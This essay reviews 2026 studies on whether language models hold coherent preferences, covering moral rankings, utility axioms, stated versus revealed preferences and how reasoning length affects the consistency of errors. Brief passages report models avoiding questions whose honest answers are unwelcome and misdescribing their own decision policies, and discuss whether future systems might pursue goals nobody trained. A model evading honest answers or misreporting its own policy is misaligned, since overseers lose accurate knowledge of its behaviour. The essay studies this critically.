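Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The descriptions came in six sets of seven, graded by severity. They presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the models.

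They did not need repeated runs, because they read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from each model before it wrote anything. They ran all the models with reasoning off and tested each set of choices in three ways:

- Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted one ranking in the weak sense that the model chose the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time for every pair.
- Eight sets met a stricter standard, in which the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair. Six of these came from GPT-5.2.
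- Thirteen sets fitted a mixture of rankings.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that when choices are transitive, a single ranking usually explains them, and they find little evidence that models switch between rankings.

A model's choices can fit one ranking without the model ranking moral principles. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or how the choices violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. One set of seven wrongs included a woman deliberately running over a squirrel and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team. Grok ranked running over the squirrel first in one order, but in the other it ranked it sixth and the bake sale third.

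In five of the 30 cases, including this one, at least 17 of the 21 choices reversed. A model that mostly picks whichever description is in a given position would show this pattern. It could even produce a perfect ranking if the order of the descriptions in each pair followed one list of principles. Some of the 36 successes may therefore reflect the position of the descriptions rather than the model's moral preferences.

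When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all six sets of descriptions and both orders, four of the five models fitted both one ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. The researchers call this an artefact of averaging and report that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of those models' rankings for individual sets. Their detailed results confirm this for DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking for one set in both orders. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture, although its choices did not fit one for any of the six sets in either order. Averaging can produce a fit to a mixture in this way, but if a model's choices fit a mixture for every set and order, the averaged choices must fit one too, because an average of mixtures is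 itself a mixture.

"Artefact" may be too strong a word for part of this. Averaging the two orders is a standard way to remove a preference for one position, and it could reveal a real underlying tendency. Averaging over six different sets of descriptions is harder to justify, because it combines answers to different questions. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people had rated the physical harm as more serious than the disloyalty in every set. The models may have been responding to severity rather than to the principle.

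### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues report that one ranking cannot explain the choices, while Wasson and colleagues report that one ranking explains most sets of choices and a mixture explains few. Much of this conflict comes from how they test whether a set fits one ranking. Wasson and colleagues require only the weak condition, while Chawla and colleagues require the strong one. Choices at rates of 90%, 90% and 60% meet the weak condition but not the strong one.

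Wasson and colleagues' results suggest that most of the sets that fitted a single ranking would have failed the stricter test. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture, so at least 23 of the 36 that fitted one ranking did not fit a mixture. Suppose a ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, but the three choice rates break the mixture condition. Then X must beat Z less often than X beats Y and less often than Y beats Z, which also breaks strong stochastic transitivity. With seven options, a set can fail the mixture test in more complicated ways, so this does not prove that all 23 would fail the stricter test. Still, both studies probably support the conclusion that a fixed utility for each option, plus independent noise, describes models' choices poorly.

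They also test mixtures differently. Wasson and colleagues ask whether some mixture of rankings reproduces the probabilities almost exactly. This test can reject a model that follows one ranking almost perfectly, as in the last row of the table, where the rates are 99%, 99% and 95%. Llama 4 is a real example. One of its sets met the 90% standard for a single ranking, but none of them fitted a mixture. Chawla and colleagues ask only whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking. Their mixture is a special case of the general model that Wasson and colleagues tested, so it could predict better than one ranking and still fail Wasson and colleagues' test.

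Pooling may explain some of the remaining difference. Chawla and colleagues checked for intransitivity within each wording and order, but their mixture model doesn't account for the order of the options. If a model has a different ranking for each order, like Grok with the squirrel, the pooled choices will look like a mixture of two rankings. A user who always gave the options in the same order would see only one ranking.

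The tasks and models differ too. Wasson and colleagues compared seven wrongs at a time, mostly with large commercial models, while Chawla and colleagues compared 50 items with smaller open models. Nobody has run both tests on the same choices, so the effect of these differences is unknown. The best check would apply both tests to one set of answers, with the wording and order kept fixed.

If the model has one ranking and makes random errors, the doctor can usually recover that ranking by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If the model switches between rankings, the majority answers can be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) even after thousands of runs, as in Condorcet's paradox.

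### Do the amounts fit as well as the order?

A ranking can be transitive while the strengths of the preferences contradict each other. Suppose a model's answers put X at $10 more than Y, Y at $10 more than Z, and X at $50 more than Z. The order is consistent, but no set of dollar values can produce all three differences.

Ford and colleagues tested for such contradictions in the judgements they collected about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They assumed that an offer's value to the customer is the item's value minus its price. For each group of questions, they found the dollar values that best fit all the model's answers and measured the remaining error. They averaged 15 answers to each question.

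There were nine groups of questions, one for each of three customer descriptions in each of three markets. For five of the six models, no set of values could explain the answers in any group. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four groups, probably because its answers varied so much between calls that it was hard to distinguish inconsistency from noise in the test. This doesn't make it the most consistent model, and its remaining error for hotels was the largest of all, at 45% of the typical price.

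The remaining errors were 2 to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19 to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions used only three rooms, at three prices each, so three values had to account for all the answers. This makes a close fit harder, so the larger errors may not mean that the models are worse at judging hotels.

Ford and colleagues also checked individual comparisons. Estimating the values of two offers separately gave a significantly different result from comparing them directly in 42 to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13% of cases. In a second check, the researchers compared a direct judgement of two offers with the sum of two smaller steps through a third offer. The results differed significantly in 6 to 69% of cases but clearly favoured opposite offers in at most 4%.

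These results concern a model's estimates of another person's preferences, and a model could be bad at this task but still have coherent preferences of its own. The assumption about prices can also fail for real customers. For example, someone with a strict $300 budget does not treat a rise from $290 to $310 like a rise from $200 to $220.

### Reasoning and expected utility

Many decisions involve risk, so it isn't enough to rank certain outcomes. Expected utility theory says that a rational person chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, behaves as if they were following this rule. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on each axiom:

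- Completeness means being able to compare any two options. The researchers asked each question in both orders, for example about $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and counted it as a failure if the answer changed or the model could not compare the options.
- For transitivity, they asked about sets of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent and letting someone die.
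- Continuity means that some gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as the outcome in between. The models chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100%, they should have switched to the gamble once and not switched back.
- Independence means that adding the same possibility to both options should not change the preference. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if both gambles otherwise pay $10.

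Models satisfied the axioms more often with reasoning turned on, across several families and sizes. The researchers conclude that models without reasoning are unsuitable for economic experiments that assume coherent preferences.

Part of this improvement may come from better arithmetic. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt told the model to maximise its money. The gamble in the continuity test is worth $10 plus $20 times the chance of winning the larger prize, so it becomes better than $20 when that chance passes 50%. A model that works this out will pass even if it has no preferences of its own. The tests of completeness and transitivity are better evidence about preferences, because their prompts did not always specify a goal.

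Tak and colleagues then tried to influence the models with emotions such as fear and anger, either by prompting them to act as if they felt the emotion or by changing their activations. In their chains of thought, the prompted models calmly considered what a frightened or angry person would do. Changing the activations could make the chain of thought itself sound emotional, and in one case it included the words "I'm shaking".

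Both methods reduced compliance with the axioms modestly, but they sometimes changed the choices a great deal. A small Qwen3 model with reasoning on normally took a gamble when the gamble's average payout was higher than the certain amount. After a prompt to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. After a prompt to feel anger, it sometimes gambled even when the average payout was lower. Changing the activations had smaller effects, and the model still responded to the size of the payout.

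A model that refuses every gamble is consistent, but its preferences differ from those it had before the prompt. Coherence within one condition is therefore weak evidence of agreement between conditions, including between reasoning modes. *Incoherent Values?* scored each mode separately, so a model could do well in both and still prefer different outcomes in each.

The axioms also leave out some inconsistencies that matter in practice. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 to price various objects, the price it gave for selling an object was lower than the price it gave for buying the same one, the reverse of what people usually do. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful may have taught the model to offer generous prices. This pattern violates procedure invariance, and a trader could profit by selling the model an object and buying it back for less.

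## Do models choose by the principles they state?

Suppose the doctor first asks the model whether a scarce bed should go to the patient most likely to benefit or to the one who arrived first. The model's answer is the patient most likely to benefit. She then describes patients A and B, and the model gives the bed to A, who arrived first but is less likely to benefit. If it always picked the first arrival, its choices would all fit a single ranking but would contradict the principle it stated.

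Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they value, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show they value. In research on language models, a stated preference is usually the answer to a general question about values, and a revealed preference is the option the model picks in a concrete case.

### General questions and concrete cases

*Alignment Revisited* compared the principles models state with the choices they make. It used 23 general questions, each about a choice between principles. The researchers asked every question in its original form and in ten rewordings, and counted a principle as the model's stated preference if it won more than half of the 11 answers. They then wrote 124 concrete cases, about five per question. The cases for each question differed in one feature at a time, such as the number of people at risk, what other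 people had chosen, or the sex of the person deciding.

The study's main measure, deviation, is the difference between how often a model favours a principle in general and how often it follows that principle in the cases. In the study's worked example, a model favours a principle in 9 of 11 general answers (82%) and follows it in 5 of 10 cases (50%), a deviation of 32 percentage points. The average deviation was 37.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 35.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

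The 37-point deviation is the difference between how often the models favoured a principle in general answers and how often they followed it in concrete cases, so it does not mean that they broke their principles in 37% of cases. A model that favoured a principle in 60% of its general answers and followed it in 97% of cases would have the same deviation. The samples are also small. If a model had an 80% chance of favouring the principle on every question of either kind, its rates across 11 general answers and five concrete ones would still differ by about 17 points on average.

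Some of the cases also may not test the principle. GPT-4.1 said that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five. It refused to swerve into two people to save five, which the researchers count as a departure from utilitarianism. But the model had agreed only to sacrificing one life for five, and someone could accept that and still reject sacrificing two for five without contradiction.

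The link between stated principles and concrete answers is weaker still in a question about pay. GPT-4.1 stated that pay should reflect contribution. It was then asked why a colleague who contributes 5% less than others insists on equal bonuses, and it answered that he wants to maximise his payment. When the prompt said "you" instead of "your colleague", it answered that performance is hard to measure. That is a self-serving double standard about people's motives, but neither answer addresses how anyone should be paid.

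The study also reports a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, on which GPT-4.1 scored 0.70 and Gemini 0.42, and concludes that context affects GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. But this measure uses the same answers as the deviation, so it adds no evidence about internal reasoning. It mainly gives extra weight to changes from a nearly unanimous starting point. By the study's formula, a fall from 100% to 50% scores 1.20, while a fall from 75% to 25% scores 0.24.

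The researchers had to leave out a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions even when prompted to choose. It did take sides in the concrete cases. The researchers suspect its developer trained it to avoid taking positions, but "it depends" may also have been the most accurate answer.

### What happens when a model can say "it depends"?

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how neutral answers affect the comparison. They ranked 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, for each of 24 models by asking the model which of two values should take priority when they conflict. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, such as one in which an AI system monitors a clinical trial. Each dilemma offers two actions, and an earlier study had labelled the values that support each action. The values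 behind the chosen action scored a win, and those behind the other action scored a loss. The researchers turned these results into a second ranking using Elo, the rating system for chess players.

The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For 16 values it equals 1 − Σd²/680, where d is the number of places between a value's positions in the two rankings. A correlation of 0.2 means a value's two positions typically differ by about six places, and 0.7 means they differ by between three and four.

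In some conditions, the models could also answer that the two options were equal or that the answer depended on the situation. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
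| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same freedom raises the correlation in one place and eliminates it in the other because the two changes affect the quality of the rankings in opposite ways.

A model may firmly put truthfulness above creativity but have no general view on whether privacy matters more than justice. If it has to choose between those last two, its answer may depend on the wording, yet that arbitrary answer counts as much in the ranking as the firm one. Allowing neutral answers removes many of these arbitrary results, so the ranking reflects firmer priorities. Given that option, the models answered between 48% and 100% of the general questions neutrally, so forced choice had been producing many preferences that they did not otherwise express.

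Forced choices were useful even when the model's preference was weak, because each value appears in many dilemmas and even a slight tendency to protect privacy, for example, shows up in the total. When neutral answers were available, some models gave them in nearly every dilemma. If a model is neutral in 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 are left to rank 16 values. Those 60 may also be unusual cases in which one action is plainly reckless, so the choice is little evidence of the model's values.

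A standard formula for the effect of measurement error shows how this works. If r_s and r_r are the reliabilities of the stated and revealed rankings, meaning how well each would correlate with a second ranking made in the same way from fresh questions, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_s × r_r).

The observed correlation between a model's stated and revealed rankings can change even when its values and its tendency to act on them stay the same. For example, a hypothetical model might have a true correlation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9 for its forced choices in the dilemmas. If forcing its general answers gives them a reliability of only 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.42. If allowing neutral general answers raises that reliability to 0.8, the observed correlation rises to 0.68. If allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well reduces the reliability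 of the revealed ranking to 0.05, the observed correlation falls to 0.16.

Chance alone can explain negative correlations too. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 values average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so some will be well below zero.

Noise probably doesn't explain the whole rise for Llama 3.1 405B. For noise alone to produce a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.7, the forced general answers would have to be only a twelfth as reliable as the others, by the same formula. Forced choice may also have biased the answers, for example towards values that sound more virtuous in the abstract. Differences in wording may have contributed too, because Mahajan and colleagues took the forced-choice method from an earlier study and wrote new prompts for the version with neutral answers.

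A forced choice is still a fair test of what a model will do when someone has to act, such as when a hospital has only one bed and must decide who gets it. But a forced answer to a general question is poor evidence that the model holds a principle. If a later choice contradicts that answer, the contradiction may show only that the model never held a principle on the question.

### Do preferred outcomes make a model try harder?

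A measured preference might also affect what a model does when it isn't asked to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving one cockroach, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%.

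They then offered the outcomes as rewards for good writing. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the reward.

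| Comparison | How often the first entry won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% has a confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6%, so chance could easily explain it. The judges called 54% of these comparisons a tie. The models could write better when told to, and the judges could tell the difference, so a lack of ability in either doesn't explain why the rewards had no detectable effect. Turning reasoning on for the essays did not change the result, and a larger difference in utility did not reliably produce an effect.

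Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. Their results support this but don't show that the measured preferences are irrelevant to everything a model does. A good doctor can have a favourite charity and still treat her patients equally well whichever charity receives her fee. An earlier study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman summarise, found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may therefore matter more when the output is a recommendation, as in triage.

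Preferences measured in one setting may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the final round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual outcomes, most consistently in how much money the models kept for themselves.

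### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that *Alignment Revisited* did not test revealed preferences, because the choice about the swerving car was hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the chosen one.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, the models usually preferred the shorter version more strongly for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer and tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that they would reject such a question in about 86% of comparisons with an otherwise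 similar one.

The researchers also let the models write about anything they liked, then wrote questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every type of question that people had actually asked. Wang and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to have instilled such preferences on purpose, since they want models to do tedious work and help with real questions.

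In a third experiment, the models chose among professional tasks from different industries. They tended to prefer scientific and technical work to real estate, but they agreed with one another less than they did about the questions. The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but they did not tell the models about this limit, so it should not have affected the choices.

These results are good evidence that models have stable tendencies to pick some tasks over others, but they are weak evidence on whether models follow the principles they state, because Wang and colleagues did not ask the models what principles should guide the choice. Even a stated commitment to honesty would not clearly conflict with avoiding an awkward question, since avoiding a question is not lying. It is also unclear how much having to do the chosen task affects the choice. The model still names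 its choice on the first line, as it would in a hypothetical test, and the study does not compare these choices with hypothetical ones between the same tasks.

The order of the options also strongly affected the models' choices, and the researchers removed this effect from their preference scores. When choosing professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Among models that did not reason, the average bias would turn an even choice between two such tasks into a 92 to 8 split. Among models that always reasoned, or did so when they judged it useful, the split would be 64 to 36. Reasoning may have reduced the bias, but the two groups also differed in capability and training.

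### Is the gap in the models or in the tests?

If the gap comes from how models are questioned, better questions should close it. Mahajan and colleagues' results support this explanation, since Llama's correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.7 without any change to the model or the dilemmas. If models instead fail to act on their principles, some of the gap should remain even with better questions, and reminding models of their principles might narrow it.

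Mahajan and colleagues tested such a reminder by putting each model's own stated ranking in its instructions, along with an order to follow it strictly. A few models became more consistent with their rankings, but many, including the Claude models, became less consistent. This suggests that forgotten principles are not the main cause of the inconsistency. However, the instruction was stricter than the stated rankings, since a statement that privacy generally outweighs creativity does not imply that it always does.

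*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared models' advice with the values they stated for each case, rather than with their general principles. For each request for advice, a model rated whether its answer should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security and achievement. It then wrote the advice, either at once or after four steps of reasoning, and another model identified the values in the text. The study scored the match between the ratings and the advice using F1, averaged over the three possible ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

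| Model | Advice at once | Reasoning first | Random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

The match was poor even though the models had rated the values for the same situation they were advising on and could give neutral ratings. Having the models reason first made the match slightly worse for three of the four. But part of the mismatch comes from the scoring. If a model rates kindness as a value to encourage and then writes kind advice without mentioning kindness as a consideration, the judge may record no position on it. The judge's labels also agreed only moderately well with human labels (a kappa of about 0.62).

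Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers, they inferred how much weight each model gave to a missed disease relative to a false alarm. They also asked each model to state that weight.

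Suppose a model says that missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving deferral aside, it should diagnose the disease whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. If it diagnoses the disease only above 40%, it is treating a missed disease as only 1.5 times as bad. Yamin and colleagues report that the models' decisions were fairly consistent with some weighting of the possible outcomes, but that all of the models struggled to describe that weighting accurately or to adopt a different one on request. Forced choice can't easily explain this, because the models were free to defer.

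Misunderstanding the values is also unlikely to be the whole problem. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models were better at identifying which action fitted a given value than at choosing that action when told to answer as someone who held the value. The gap was modest, at most about 10% on questions where they had identified the action correctly.

Much of the mismatch in studies that force a model to rank abstract values therefore probably comes from how they question the model, and *Alignment Revisited* adds to it by using cases that don't follow from the principle. The medical results are the best evidence that models' choices would still differ from their stated principles under fairer questions. They suggest that a model can follow a fairly consistent policy but describe it wrongly, which is a different failure from having a principle and ignoring it.

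The doctor would learn more from asking the model what its answer depends on than from forcing it to name a principle. Suppose it answers that arrival time should decide only when the patients' chances of survival are within 10 percentage points of each other. She can then vary the gap between A and B from 0 to 40 points and see where the verdict changes. If it changes at 30 points, the model's description of its policy is wrong, even if it applies the 30-point threshold to every patient.

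## Does longer reasoning make judgement steadier?

Suppose the hospital's rule is that arrival time decides only when the patients' chances are within 10 points of each other. A model that always uses a 30-point threshold makes the same mistake consistently, while a model that uses 5 points on one run and 40 on the next makes different mistakes. Longer reasoning could reduce one kind of mistake without reducing the other, so researchers need to measure them separately.

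### Two models with the same error rate

Two models each answer 100 two-option questions many times, and both are wrong 20% of the time. The first always gets the same 20 questions wrong and the other 80 right, while the second has a 20% chance of being wrong each time it answers each question.

The bias-variance decomposition is a standard way to describe this difference. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model answers a given question correctly with probability p, then its average score on that question is p. The squared bias, (1 − p)², is the squared distance between that average and a perfect score. The variance, p(1 − p), measures how much individual scores vary around the average. Their sum is the error rate, 1 − p. Error incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error.

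| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on the same 20 questions | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 20% chance of error on every question | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |

Voting over many runs would correct nearly all of the second model's errors and none of the first's.

A high error incoherence means that whatever errors a model makes tend not to repeat, not that the model is erratic. If a model has the same chance p of being right on every question, its error incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. A model that tosses a coin therefore scores 50%, while one that is right 99% of the time on every question scores 99%.

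### Longer chains and more varied errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used error incoherence to study how models fail as they reason for longer. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all as reasoning models. These models were current in the summer of 2025 and are now several generations old.

The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), along with safety questions on topics such as being disconnected. They also tried to fix bugs in real software (SWE-bench), where the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. Two attempts that failed the same tests counted as the same mistake. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

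On the multiple-choice questions, the leading models gave a probability for each option, and the main measure uses these probabilities instead of scoring answers as right or wrong. Suppose a question has two options, A is correct, and a model gives A a probability of 90% on one run and 10% on another. The error of a run is −ln of the probability given to the right answer, so the errors are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling gives 50% for each option. That average has an error of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, which takes the place of the squared bias. The remaining 0.51 is the variance, so error incoherence is 0.51/1.20, or 42%. Two other versions of the decomposition gave similar patterns.

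Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average number of tokens a model wrote while reasoning about them, divided them into equal-sized groups and calculated error incoherence for each group. For the software tasks, they counted actions instead of tokens. Error incoherence rose with reasoning length in all of these settings. Among the Qwen3 models, this relationship was almost the same at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

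On GPQA and MMLU, each attempt had a different random set of worked examples in its prompt, so some of the variance between runs in these results may come from sensitivity to those examples rather than from rerunning the same prompt.

### Is difficulty the real cause?

Models write more and make more mistakes on hard questions, so the rise in error incoherence could come from difficulty, with length only a by-product. But greater difficulty doesn't automatically raise error incoherence. By the formula above, if the questions within each group were equally hard, harder groups would have lower error incoherence, because p would be lower.

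Hägele and colleagues tried to control for question difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length and calculated error incoherence separately for the shorter and longer halves. Error incoherence was substantially higher for the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-bench, while accuracy was about the same in the two halves.

This is better evidence, but it does not show that writing more caused the scatter. Another critic has proposed an explanation that depends on the questions rather than the models. Short plausible arguments may reach only one or two of the options, while long ones can reach more. Failure to recall a fact could also cause both the length and the disagreement. Suppose a model quickly recalls a fact that points to B on half its runs, and on the other half fails to recall it, tries several approaches and ends up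 with A, C or D. The short chains would then agree and the long ones would not.

Length is a useful warning of inconsistency, because when a chain of reasoning is unusually long for its question, another run is more likely to give a different answer.

### Long chains and large budgets

Users can often set a reasoning budget, which limits or guides how much the model writes, but they can't choose a naturally short chain. When Hägele and colleagues raised the budget on GPQA, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Incoherence differed much more between naturally short and long chains than between budgets.

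The two findings are compatible. A larger budget gives the model more room in every run to find and correct a mistake. Comparing naturally long and short chains under one budget instead singles out the runs that happened to need more room. Similarly, patients who stay longest in hospital are sicker on average, but this does not mean that sending everyone home early would improve their health. A finding about naturally long chains is therefore a poor reason to choose a smaller budget.

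Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help through backtracking and error correction, but the providers do not publish how their budgets work. Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change, as expected in theory. For the model with a 20% chance of error on every question, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and leave the squared bias at 0.04, so error incoherence would fall from 80% to 50%.

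Such averaging is easy when a model can answer the same question repeatedly. It is much harder for a series of actions, because a model can't undo sending an email or deleting a file and try again.

### Can a better model be more incoherent?

Much of the argument over *The Hot Mess of AI* concerns the meaning of error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error incoherence is at least 99.9%, although it almost never errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent because its answers don't vary.

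The objection applies to more ordinary cases too. Suppose a model improves from an 80% to a 95% chance of being right on every question:

| Chance of being right | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% | 9.5% |

Error incoherence rises even though bias and variance both fall, and the model with the higher incoherence score is the one whose repeated judgements agree far more often. Variance or the rate of disagreement is therefore a better measure of whether a judgement is steady.

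Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that the ratio is meant to describe what kind of errors a model makes, regardless of how many it makes. He accepted that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. He also argued that the first example describes a fairly good situation, because if such a model does pursue a goal that nobody trained it to pursue, it is unlikely to pursue the same one in different runs. In the comments on RobertM's post, a member of the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name.

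Both sides are right about the ratio. It measures the share of error due to variance, so it can't show on its own whether a model has become steadier. But the objection only slightly weakens the findings about length. Longer and shorter attempts at the same question had similar accuracy, so a fall in total error is unlikely to explain the higher ratio, and the variance itself was probably larger in the longer attempts. Across groups of questions, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. If total error and the share due to variance both rise, the variance must rise too. RobertM does not dispute the finding about length and says the researchers could have honestly reported it.

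His criticism is stronger on model size. The abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but the results were mixed. For Qwen3 on MMLU, error incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Incoherence also rose with size in small networks trained to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum. Sohl-Dickstein maintains that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, a weaker claim that the data support. He apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent and the finding about long tasks their most robust.

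The researchers also infer that failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This inference goes well beyond the evidence. Most of the bias in these tests probably came from missing knowledge or skill, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question. A model can have such gaps without having any goal of its own.

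### More effort on easy questions

On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A plausible reason is that a model can recheck a sum or a rule in its chain of thought because everything it needs is in the text. If it misreads a picture at the start, by missing a mug for example, writing more about the picture may just repeat the mistake and leave the model consistently wrong.

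Most of the wrong answers on the exam were visual, which limits how much reasoning about text can help overall. Suppose a model is wrong on 3% of attempts, 73% of its errors are visual, as on the exam, and extra reasoning removes all the others. Its error rate would fall to 2.2%. If errors were independent, the chance of four right answers in a row would rise only from 89% to 92%. The doctor might expect a larger gain because her question is in words, but unlike the exam's questions, it has no clear right answer.

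### Brainteasers

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. In one, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the user asks whether to walk or sail. The right answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. Tang measured accuracy over all attempts and consistency, meaning the share of questions a model answered correctly every time. Tang ran two of the models both with and without reasoning mode.

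| Model | Reasoning mode | Accuracy | Right every time | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 77.3% | 71.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.3% | 74.0% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 70.7% | 63.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 74.0% | 64.0% | 10.0 |

Reasoning improved both models' accuracy by about the same amount, but it made GPT-5.4 hardly any better for someone who needs the right answer every time. With reasoning, Opus gave nine more right answers out of 300, and it got three more questions right on every run, which accounts for all nine. GPT-5.4 gave ten more right answers, but it got only one more question right on every run, which accounts for three of them. The other seven were on questions that it still got wrong on some runs.

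Accuracy alone would also have hidden a large difference between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning mode had almost the same accuracy as GPT-5.4 with it (74.3%), but was right every time on only 58% of the questions.

These figures probably rest on three attempts per question. Tang describes ten attempts, but the results table lists 300 answers per model for 100 questions. Ten attempts would probably lower every consistency score.

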